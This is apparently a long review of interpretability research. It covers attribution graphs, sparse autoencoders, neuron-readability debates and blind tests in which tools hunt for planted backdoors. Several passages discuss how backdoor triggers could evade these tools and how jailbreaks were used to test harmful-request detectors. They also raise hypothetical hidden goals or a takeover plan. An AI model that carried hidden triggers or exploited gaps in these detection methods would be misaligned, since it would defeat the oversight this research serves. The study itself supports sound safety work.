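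In 2024 researchers at the AI company Anthropic extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial language models. One feature they found responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held this feature at a very high value, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, and Anthropic briefly released the altered model publicly as Golden Gate Claude. The experiment showed that the feature could influence what the model wrote, but not what the feature does at ordinary strengths or how it works with other features to produce an answer.

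### From Dallas to Austin

Anthropic's researchers developed attribution graphs to trace how features combine. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps between one prompt and the model's next word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence during training.

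A transformer has attention layers, which move information between words, and layers of neurons, which process it at each word. The researchers first trained a substitute for the neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder, with 30 million features. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it learns to predict the neurons' output from their input, and each feature can contribute to every later layer. The substitute is not very accurate by itself. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the best version predicted the same next word as the original on half of the test prompts. The researchers therefore added correction terms, called error nodes, to make up the difference on the prompt they were studying. They also copied the original model's attention pattern and held it fixed.

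With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the error nodes. A feature s contributes to a later feature t the amount

aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the strength of the connection between them on this prompt. If a "Texas" feature had an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it would contribute 2. The contributions become the arrows of the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the parts with little influence on the answer. This typically discards about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. The researchers then read texts that activate each remaining feature, give it a label, and group similar features by hand.

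In the finished graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Together they promote "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

These findings describe the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested whether they also held for Claude 3.5 Haiku by altering the corresponding activations in the original model. They took the features for California from a matching prompt about Oakland.

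| Change to the original model | Answers it then gave |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | Capitals of other states |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Words other than capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Sacramento |

The last result would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised a sentence about Dallas. The researchers had also settled on their labels and groups before running these tests, which made it harder to fit their explanation to the results.

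They found something similar in a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Comparable changes at other positions did not affect the rhyme. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated.

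Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, reports that researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended this kind of work. This makes it less likely that the method works only for the people who invented it.

### How much the graphs leave out

The Dallas experiment is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can take two steps of reasoning without writing down the first, and failures on other prompts would not change that. But it can't show how much of the network works in a way people could understand. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because researchers picked the prompts, this figure is not an estimate of the success rate in everyday use. The published examples were chosen from the successes, and Lindsey and colleagues say that even in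 those they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Attention accounts for much of what the graphs miss. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model continued with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model picked out that word because it came after "Aunt". Older methods had already revealed this mechanism in simpler models. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph connects the answer "B" to the option labelled B but omits how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

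The error nodes are a problem on unusual inputs. When the researchers disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capital letters, the model refused it. Nobody could trace where the refusal came from, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which have no interpretation. This is a serious weakness for anyone looking for a backdoor, since a trigger may be the kind of unusual input that the substitute handles badly.

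A graph also shows only active features, although an inactive feature can be the reason for an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer about somebody, a researcher has to know that these features should have been active. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

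Individual features may be narrower than their labels suggest. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Each supposed "say during" feature was active on only some of the prompts, so the researchers had to group features by hand.

The substitute may also reach the right answer through different steps from the real model. Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier feature in the real model (ablation). That is a fairly good match, but errors build up over several layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example using a small artificial network whose true workings are known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step connections that gave the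 same output, and the usual sparsity penalty encouraged this. The direct connection from Dallas to Austin could be partly an artefact of the same kind. The two-step route has stronger support because of the California test.

Lindsey and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually use such graphs to look for deception or hidden goals. But they say that finding nothing would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe, since their method could easily have missed the problem.

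### Checking features against a random network

An autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features, too many to examine by hand, so researchers usually use a language model to interpret them. The model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description. Researchers then give it new examples with certain words marked, and it uses the description to judge which markings are correct. A feature gets a high score if these judgements are accurate.

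In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this scoring method in the same way that Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A random model has learned nothing about language, so its features should score much worse, but in many settings they scored about as well as those from the trained model.

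Heap and colleagues suspect that the structure comes from the text. A random network still turns each word into its own consistent pattern of activations, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to a single word. Such a feature is very easy to describe. When they gave the trained model new random numbers for a word each time it occurred, the scores fell almost to chance.

The features did differ in a way that the scores didn't reflect. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as expected if they represented something more abstract, while in the random models they responded to only one word or a few. The gap in scores was also larger for small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that automatic scores differed between their one-layer transformer and a random one. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that a high average score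 is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned, not that autoencoders find nothing.

Korznikov and colleagues instead randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model alone. In one version they fixed the features' directions at random values. In another they fixed the encoder weights, which largely determine what activates each feature. In the mildest version they allowed each direction to turn by no more than about 37 degrees from its random starting point. On Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, the altered autoencoders did nearly as well as ordinary ones:

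| Measure (higher is better) | Ordinary autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making a targeted change to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A turn of 37 degrees allows for some learning, so the comparison isn't always with pure noise. Still, most people who saw only the right-hand column would have taken it as a sign of success.

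They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features represented in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were common and others very rare, as in real text. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, yet their reconstructions explained 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth kind recovered 43%. When the researchers made all the features equally common, the fourth kind recovered 99.9%, while at least one of the others found almost none. An autoencoder can thus reproduce a network's activations well while missing most of their features, and the features it misses are the rare ones. A feature for a backdoor's trigger would probably be very rare in the text used to train an autoencoder.

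These checks cast less doubt on the Dallas experiment, which didn't depend on automatic scores. A random network can't produce the capitals, so there would be no answer to change from Austin to Sacramento.

### A simpler tool for a practical task

Sparse autoencoders could be flawed and still be useful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this by using them to detect requests for help with something harmful, a task that matters to companies running chatbots (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025). The team trained detectors on one collection of prompts and tested them on others, which included new jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) and new harmless prompts that looked dangerous.

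A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's raw activations, was almost perfect on both the familiar and the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples, and one that used about 20 did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. Further training of the autoencoder on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap. The researchers had expected the autoencoder to have an advantage on new prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to fit accidental quirks of the training examples than one that can use every activation.

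A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information. Smith and colleagues point out that the model may instead have no single concept of harmful intent, and that the probe may work by combining many concepts. In that case the autoencoder might be working properly but still be unsuited to detecting harmful intent.

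An autoencoder might reveal something that nobody has thought to label, which a probe can't do. Smith and colleagues' autoencoder revealed that the harmful and harmless prompts in their training data had different formatting, such as brackets at the end. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods gave similar results for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data. Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They still recommended the tool for exploring mysterious failures, but doubted that it would transform the field.

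### Building a network that is easier to read

Developers could try to train models whose neurons each represent one feature, rather than separating the features after training. Bricken and colleagues had tried this by forcing most neurons to be inactive at any one time, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. They explain why using the example of a single neuron that can only be on or off. Four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common, never occur together, and each predict a different next word. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts A's word correctly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that training tries to reduce, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, but its loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours a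 polysemantic neuron.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each neuron was connected to only a few others. They could then isolate compact circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Training can therefore produce readable circuits, at least for simple tasks, but these models need far more computation than ordinary ones of similar ability, and anyone who wants to understand an existing commercial model still has to work with its dense connections.

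### Describing activations in words

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves", because experts still have to interpret the output. The method it introduces produces ordinary text instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, started with two copies of the language model they wanted to study. One copy, V, learns to turn an activation h into a short description. The other, R, learns to turn the description back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

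‖h − R(V(h))‖²

so the description has to contain whatever R needs to rebuild the activation. Nothing in the formula requires it to be true, or even readable. The researchers gave the pair a head start by training them first on summaries written by another Claude model. By the end of training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The descriptions helped to explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. They mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as though the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, and they found some.

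Without that kind of confirmation, the descriptions are risky to rely on because they often contain false statements. One description for a passage about Korean historical records named a work that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring words. But they could check only claims about the text the model had read, not claims about what it was "thinking". V is itself a powerful language model, so it could also guess things that the activation does not contain.

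Interventions provide a partial check. The researchers repeated the rhyme experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description at the line break, and used R to convert the edit into a change in the model's activations. The model ended its line with "mouse" or "house" more often than with anything else, but the change worked only about half the time and some of the lines were garbled. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words), so it is impractical to cover even one very long conversation. Anthropic still uses the method when it audits new models.

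### The words a model is ready to use

Another method from Anthropic looks for concepts that a model could put into words if somebody asked. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change in the activations there would affect the activations in the final layer, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

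J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ stands for the activations in layer ℓ and h_final for those in the final layer, at the same word or a later one. To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's last step, which converts final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later in the text.

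For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the part of the activation that stood for "spider" with the part for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of the same type, the swap produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are stronger evidence than a few hand-picked successes because they include the failures, but they apply to questions chosen because the answer depends on one intermediate idea that has a name. The basic lens can't name a concept that takes more than one token to write. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

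Gurnee and colleagues also found that about 25 of the lens's directions are meaningfully active at any moment, and that together these account for no more than 10% of the variation in the activations. Removing the ten strongest directions at each word across a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero, but the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

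An experiment with a Spanish passage shows that a model can use the passage's language in two separate ways. Researchers replaced the representation that the lens reads as "Spanish" with the one it reads as "French". When they then asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Continuing in the right language therefore doesn't depend on the part of the model that the lens can read.

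A backdoor might likewise be an automatic response to its trigger that never passes through the concepts the lens detects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a related concern about their own method, that a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe the trigger even when other techniques can detect it in the activations.

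## Measurements of whether single neurons are readable

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders because they believed that most neurons were polysemantic, a belief based on a few striking examples and early attempts to describe neurons in bulk. In October and November 2026 several teams re-examined neurons and judged them much more readable, though critics dispute the teams' counting methods. If a network's neurons are readable, researchers can study it directly, without training a second network that may misrepresent it.

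### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known mixed neuron is in Inception V1, the image network that Borowski and colleagues later used in their experiment. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described it as "one neuron that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs" (quoted in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*).

In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI automated the labelling of neurons in language models. The language model GPT-4 described each neuron from passages that activated it, as in the later scoring of autoencoder features, but then had to predict from the description alone how strongly the neuron would respond to each word of a passage. The share of variance that such predictions capture is usually calculated as

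1 − (average squared error of the predictions ÷ variance of the real activations)

so perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. GPT-2 XL, an early language model, has about 307,000 neurons. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4's descriptions captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of them, or 1.7%. A low score could mean that the neuron was a mixture, but also that GPT-4 had missed the point or that a short description was too crude.

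Other early measurements were also discouraging. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons had counterparts in the other models that consistently activated on the same text. Those neurons usually had clear interpretations, but the study doesn't show that the rest were unreadable, since a neuron could be readable and unique to one model.

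### A V shape instead of a mixture

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's essay of 15 October 2026, withdrew the original interpretation of the cat-and-car neuron. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, thinks the neuron detects a V shape, which appears in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train also activate the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a dobermann's face and a snail's shell as examples that do not activate it. A revision to the essay on 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, whose common feature is the V shape.

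One can find a common feature in almost any short list of objects, so finding one is weak evidence unless it predicts something new. The V shape does, because nobody would have expected a "cat and car" neuron to respond to a pool table. Other mixtures are harder to explain by a common feature. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a neuron in the image network ResNet-50 that responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another that responds to clock faces and combination locks, which both have dials, but also to tall birds that walk on the ground.

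Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what the essay calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron branches into neighbouring meanings during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think its meanings were unrelated. Under superposition, by contrast, knowing one of a neuron's meanings would not help to guess the others.

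The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a more extreme case from the essay. A neuron in a large language model responded mainly to "pr", but also to some web addresses in Base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) and some Bengali. These inputs looked unrelated, but when Cammarata decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words, and the Bengali translated into "pr" words too.

Cammarata also reconsidered a circuit in Inception V1 that was the original example of superposition. The circuit seemed to spread information about cars across several dog neurons, so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right form.

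The essay's best evidence is an experiment on Inception V1, whose last layer had almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements developed since to help deep layers learn, and found 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. Versions covering a 300-fold range of sizes were also readable. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. If a shortage of neurons forced networks to combine unrelated things, the smallest versions should have combined them most.

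These results are hard to reconcile with those of Zimmermann and colleagues, whose participants found none of the later image networks easier to interpret than the original Inception V1. That study used different networks and asked people to predict responses to new photographs, which is a stricter test than recognising a theme. Running the same test on Cammarata's retrained network would show whether its neurons are more predictable or only look tidier. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons in the image network AlexNet gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, though Cammarata could object that AlexNet is also an old design.

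### Counting poles and jobs

In Cammarata's preliminary audit of Alibaba's open language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" had one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

A pole is one end of a neuron's range. In most recent language models, each neuron calculates two weighted sums of its inputs, a gate g and a second sum u, and its activation is

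a = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The neuron can therefore be strongly active in either direction, as three made-up inputs show.

| Input | Gate g | Second sum u | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 11.8 |
| B | 4 | −3 | −11.8 |
| C | −4 | 3 | −0.2 |

A neuron's positive pole responds to one kind of input and its negative pole to another. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, show that the two poles respond to nearly perpendicular directions in the input and so need not be related. They therefore count each neuron as two features. Cammarata's total likewise includes two successes for a neuron with two unrelated poles that each have a single function, although someone counting whole neurons might call it mixed. If 90% of poles had one main function and the two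 poles of a neuron were independent, both poles would have one main function in only 81% of neurons.

The percentage also depends on how weak an activation the auditor counts. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Another responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. If the auditor includes the weak activations, each neuron has several related functions instead of one. Cammarata looked more closely at some small samples and found that about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations counted.

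The auditor must also decide what counts as one job. Cammarata notes that detecting closely related idioms in two languages could be one job or two. The auditing tool looked only at the text before a word, so it listed unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that may have no natural description in human language, and note that a neuron's meanings may be unrelated only from a human perspective. This supports Cammarata's suspicion that many mixtures reflect the observer's ignorance. It also makes the claim that a neuron has a single meaning harder to refute, because an auditor can always propose that the apparent meanings are related in a way people haven't noticed yet.

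Cammarata says the precise number matters less than why things share a neuron, and gave a figure partly because early readers of the essay wanted one. The remainder still matters. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so 2% to 4% of its poles would be roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles that nobody understands.

### Testing the descriptions

Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts, and a router selects a few experts for each token.

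They first tested how much the weak activations matter. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%. If it had started at 2.0, for example, it would have risen to 2.058, and the typical probability the model gave the correct token would have fallen from about 13.5% to 12.8%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe. But the loss is averaged over ordinary text, so it would barely change if a rare behaviour were damaged.

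They next traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron's activation and which later neurons used it, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron was mainly about Colorado but had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, and a separate model used those descriptions in three tests.

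In the first, the judge had to predict whether a neuron would activate in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That comparison is easy because a description such as "Colorado" is enough to separate a passage about Denver from a random recipe, but the description might not show whether the neuron also responds to Utah. A judge with 95% accuracy could also be wrong about most of the passages it flagged. If one passage in 1,000 activated a neuron and the judge misclassified 5% of both the activating and the non-activating passages, it would raise more than 50 false alarms for every correct one.

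Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar problem with 1,500 two-word phrases. For each phrase, the best single neuron ranked text containing it above other text 98.8% of the time on average. But in a large collection of web text, what activated these neurons most strongly was almost never the phrase. For features from a transcoder, a learned substitute for the neurons, it was the phrase 75.6% of the time. A neuron can therefore help to detect something very accurately without representing it.

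The second test of the descriptions is more demanding because it uses the size of each activation. Tigges and colleagues switched off a neuron, measured the damage to the model's predictions, and then replaced the neuron's activations with ones the judge had predicted token by token from the description. A score of 0% means the replacement was no better than leaving the neuron off, and 100% means it repaired all the damage that could be repaired. The predicted activations scored 73% where the neuron was strongly active. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture much of what individual neurons do. It doesn't show how well a model would work if descriptions replaced thousands of neurons at once, since the errors could build up.

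In the third test, the judge wrote new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. The judge probably could not have done this using a description that only summarised the known examples.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's results independently support concentrating on strong activations. A judge matched passages to neurons about as reliably as to transcoder features when the passages came from the strongest activations, but did noticeably worse with neurons when the passages came from the whole activation range. In 13 open transcoders, they also found that features closely copying single neurons often made up around half of all active features in later layers, though such copies were much rarer in early layers. Retraining a transcoder mainly reproduced these copies. Transcoders still represented many specific concepts that neurons didn't.

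### More neurons per token in larger models

Tigges and colleagues' sparsity figures came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026) reported a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Its authors are little known, and this was their first post on the discussion site LessWrong. But the test is simple and the models are public, so others can repeat it.

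They allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many for each token.

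| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

At ten seconds per neuron description, a person would need about 39 hours to read the descriptions for one token in the smallest Gemma 3 model, and 33 days without a break in the largest. Some of the increase may come from how the test is set up. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise allows them less absolute error.

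These results don't contradict the claim that most neurons have a single function, because the test didn't label any neurons. They suggest that a full account of a larger model's behaviour would be longer even if every neuron were perfectly clear. The authors planned a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure.

They also question how far results from expert neurons apply elsewhere. The Goodfire test left untouched one expert that is active for every token. When inneratom-ai counted it, the share of active neurons kept in the Goodfire model rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons responded to unusually few kinds of token, but largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. When an ordinary clustering algorithm sorted the tokens in place of the router, the neurons looked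 almost as selective. The authors hadn't yet tried this on the model that Goodfire used, and they warn that its router depends much less on what the token is.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Most of these measurements describe a neuron by the text that activates it. Each neuron also adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running calculation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the J-lens to put these vectors into words. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

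One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs that activate the neuron are a strange mixture of computer security and the New Testament, but its effect on the output is simple. An automated description of what activates it doesn't mention "John".

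Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of the model. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. The 1% figure is much more favourable than the older measurements partly because it measures what neurons add, not which inputs activate them. Someone worried about hidden behaviour needs to know which inputs set it off, and a neuron that always promotes "John" could still do so in response to an input nobody has thought of.

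Neurons chosen by their meaning already have some practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that these neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors changed a model's behaviour about as effectively as trained methods.

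### Why 1.7% and 90% are not on one scale

Mowshowitz argues that the 1.7% from 2023 and the 90% from 2026 are not comparable, although news reports often present them together as though the readable share of neurons had risen fiftyfold. The two figures come from different models, count different units and use different conditions. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata has since examined 500 random neurons from GPT-2 XL with newer AI tools, which at least keeps the model the same as in 2023.

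| Measurement | Model | Unit | Condition | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI project, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neuron | Description captures over half the variance | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Neuron | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Pole | One main job | About 90% |

With 500 neurons, chance could move the 70% figure by only about four percentage points either way. The change of condition could matter far more. Suppose that, in a sample of 100 words, a neuron's activation is 10 on "Titanic", 3 on 33 words about ships and machinery, and 0 on the other 66. A description that mentions only the *Titanic* can at best predict 10 for that word and the average of 1 for each of the others. It captures about 29% of the variance, so this neuron would fail the 2023 test. But a 2026 auditor who looked at its strongest activations would say it had one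 main job.

Better labelling tools probably also explain some of the rise. Scoring the new descriptions of GPT-2 XL with the 2023 method would show how much.

Scores on the same test can also differ greatly between networks. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) had a language model describe 100 neurons and then use each description to classify 20 new examples, half of which activated the neuron. Average accuracy was 86.6% in a network trained to keep most of its neurons inactive. That was 43% higher than in a comparable ordinary network, which implies the ordinary network scored about 61%, where guessing would give 50%. Some scoring methods are also faulty. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* applied two simple checks to the measures researchers use to score neuron descriptions, and many common ones failed.

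Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nanda calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and says several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. A stricter definition would lower the 90% figure, but it wouldn't affect the tests in which descriptions predicted a neuron's behaviour, because those don't involve counting meanings.

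Nanda's other objection is that even if every neuron had one clear meaning, researchers would still need to know how neurons work together, and it would be hard to be sure that they had found everything a neuron contributes to. Nanda imagines a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when a neuron for socks is also active. The 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a typical token form about 41 billion pairs.

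## Blind tests in which tools must find a planted fault

A description that predicts a neuron's activations well may not help someone find an unknown fault. To test that kind of search, one group of researchers trains a fault into a network, and others who don't know what it is try to find it with interpretability tools. The first group can then check the answers, which is rarely possible in a visualisation study.

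The results depend on the rules as well as the tools. If investigators know that every network has a fault, the test can't measure how often they would raise a false alarm about a healthy one. Picking a fault from a list is also easier than naming it unaided, and a team that can search the training data may find the fault without looking inside the network.

### Cues that the user doesn't suspect

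Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied whether explanations can reveal a spurious cue when the user doesn't know what to look for. This is harder than checking a specific suspicion, as when an engineer who suspects that a fish classifier relies on anglers' fingers checks whether a saliency map highlights them. The researchers added artificial cues to training data, confirmed that the resulting models relied on those cues, and tested three kinds of explanation: attributions, measures of how much a named concept affects the output, and rankings of the most influential training examples.

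All three were ineffective when the user didn't know about the cue, especially if it was something like a blurred background rather than a visible object. A heat map can mark the background, but it can't show that the blur mattered. Attributions also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a cue when it didn't, which could lead an engineer to try to fix a model that had nothing wrong with it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation on this task.

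### Twelve backdoors in one image network

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted backdoors with triggers that people could recognise. They put 12 into a ResNet-50, the image classifier that Geirhos and colleagues also used:

| Type of trigger | Example | Network's wrong answer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | Clownfish | Albatross | 93.3% |
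| Style applied to the whole image | Elephant skin | Ice cream | 100% |
| Object already in the photograph | Fork | Cicada | 30.8% |

There were four backdoors of each type. For each patch or style, Casper and colleagues altered one training image in 3,000. For each object, they changed only the labels, for example by labelling some photographs that contained a fork as cicadas. They consider the object backdoors the most realistic of the 12, since a network trained on ordinary photographs learns to associate forks with food in much the same way. The network's accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

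The first test gave 16 saliency methods a large advantage, because the images already contained the trigger patch. Most still struggled to beat a simple edge detector at marking where the patch was. An investigator who doesn't know the trigger would probably have no image containing it.

Feature synthesis, which includes feature visualisation, avoids this problem by generating new images that push the network towards a chosen answer. Casper and colleagues tested nine synthesis methods, including two of their own. Each method produced ten images per backdoor, and 100 people who saw them tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best method, people were right 49% of the time. If everyone who didn't recognise a trigger guessed at random, people recognised the trigger about 42% of the time.

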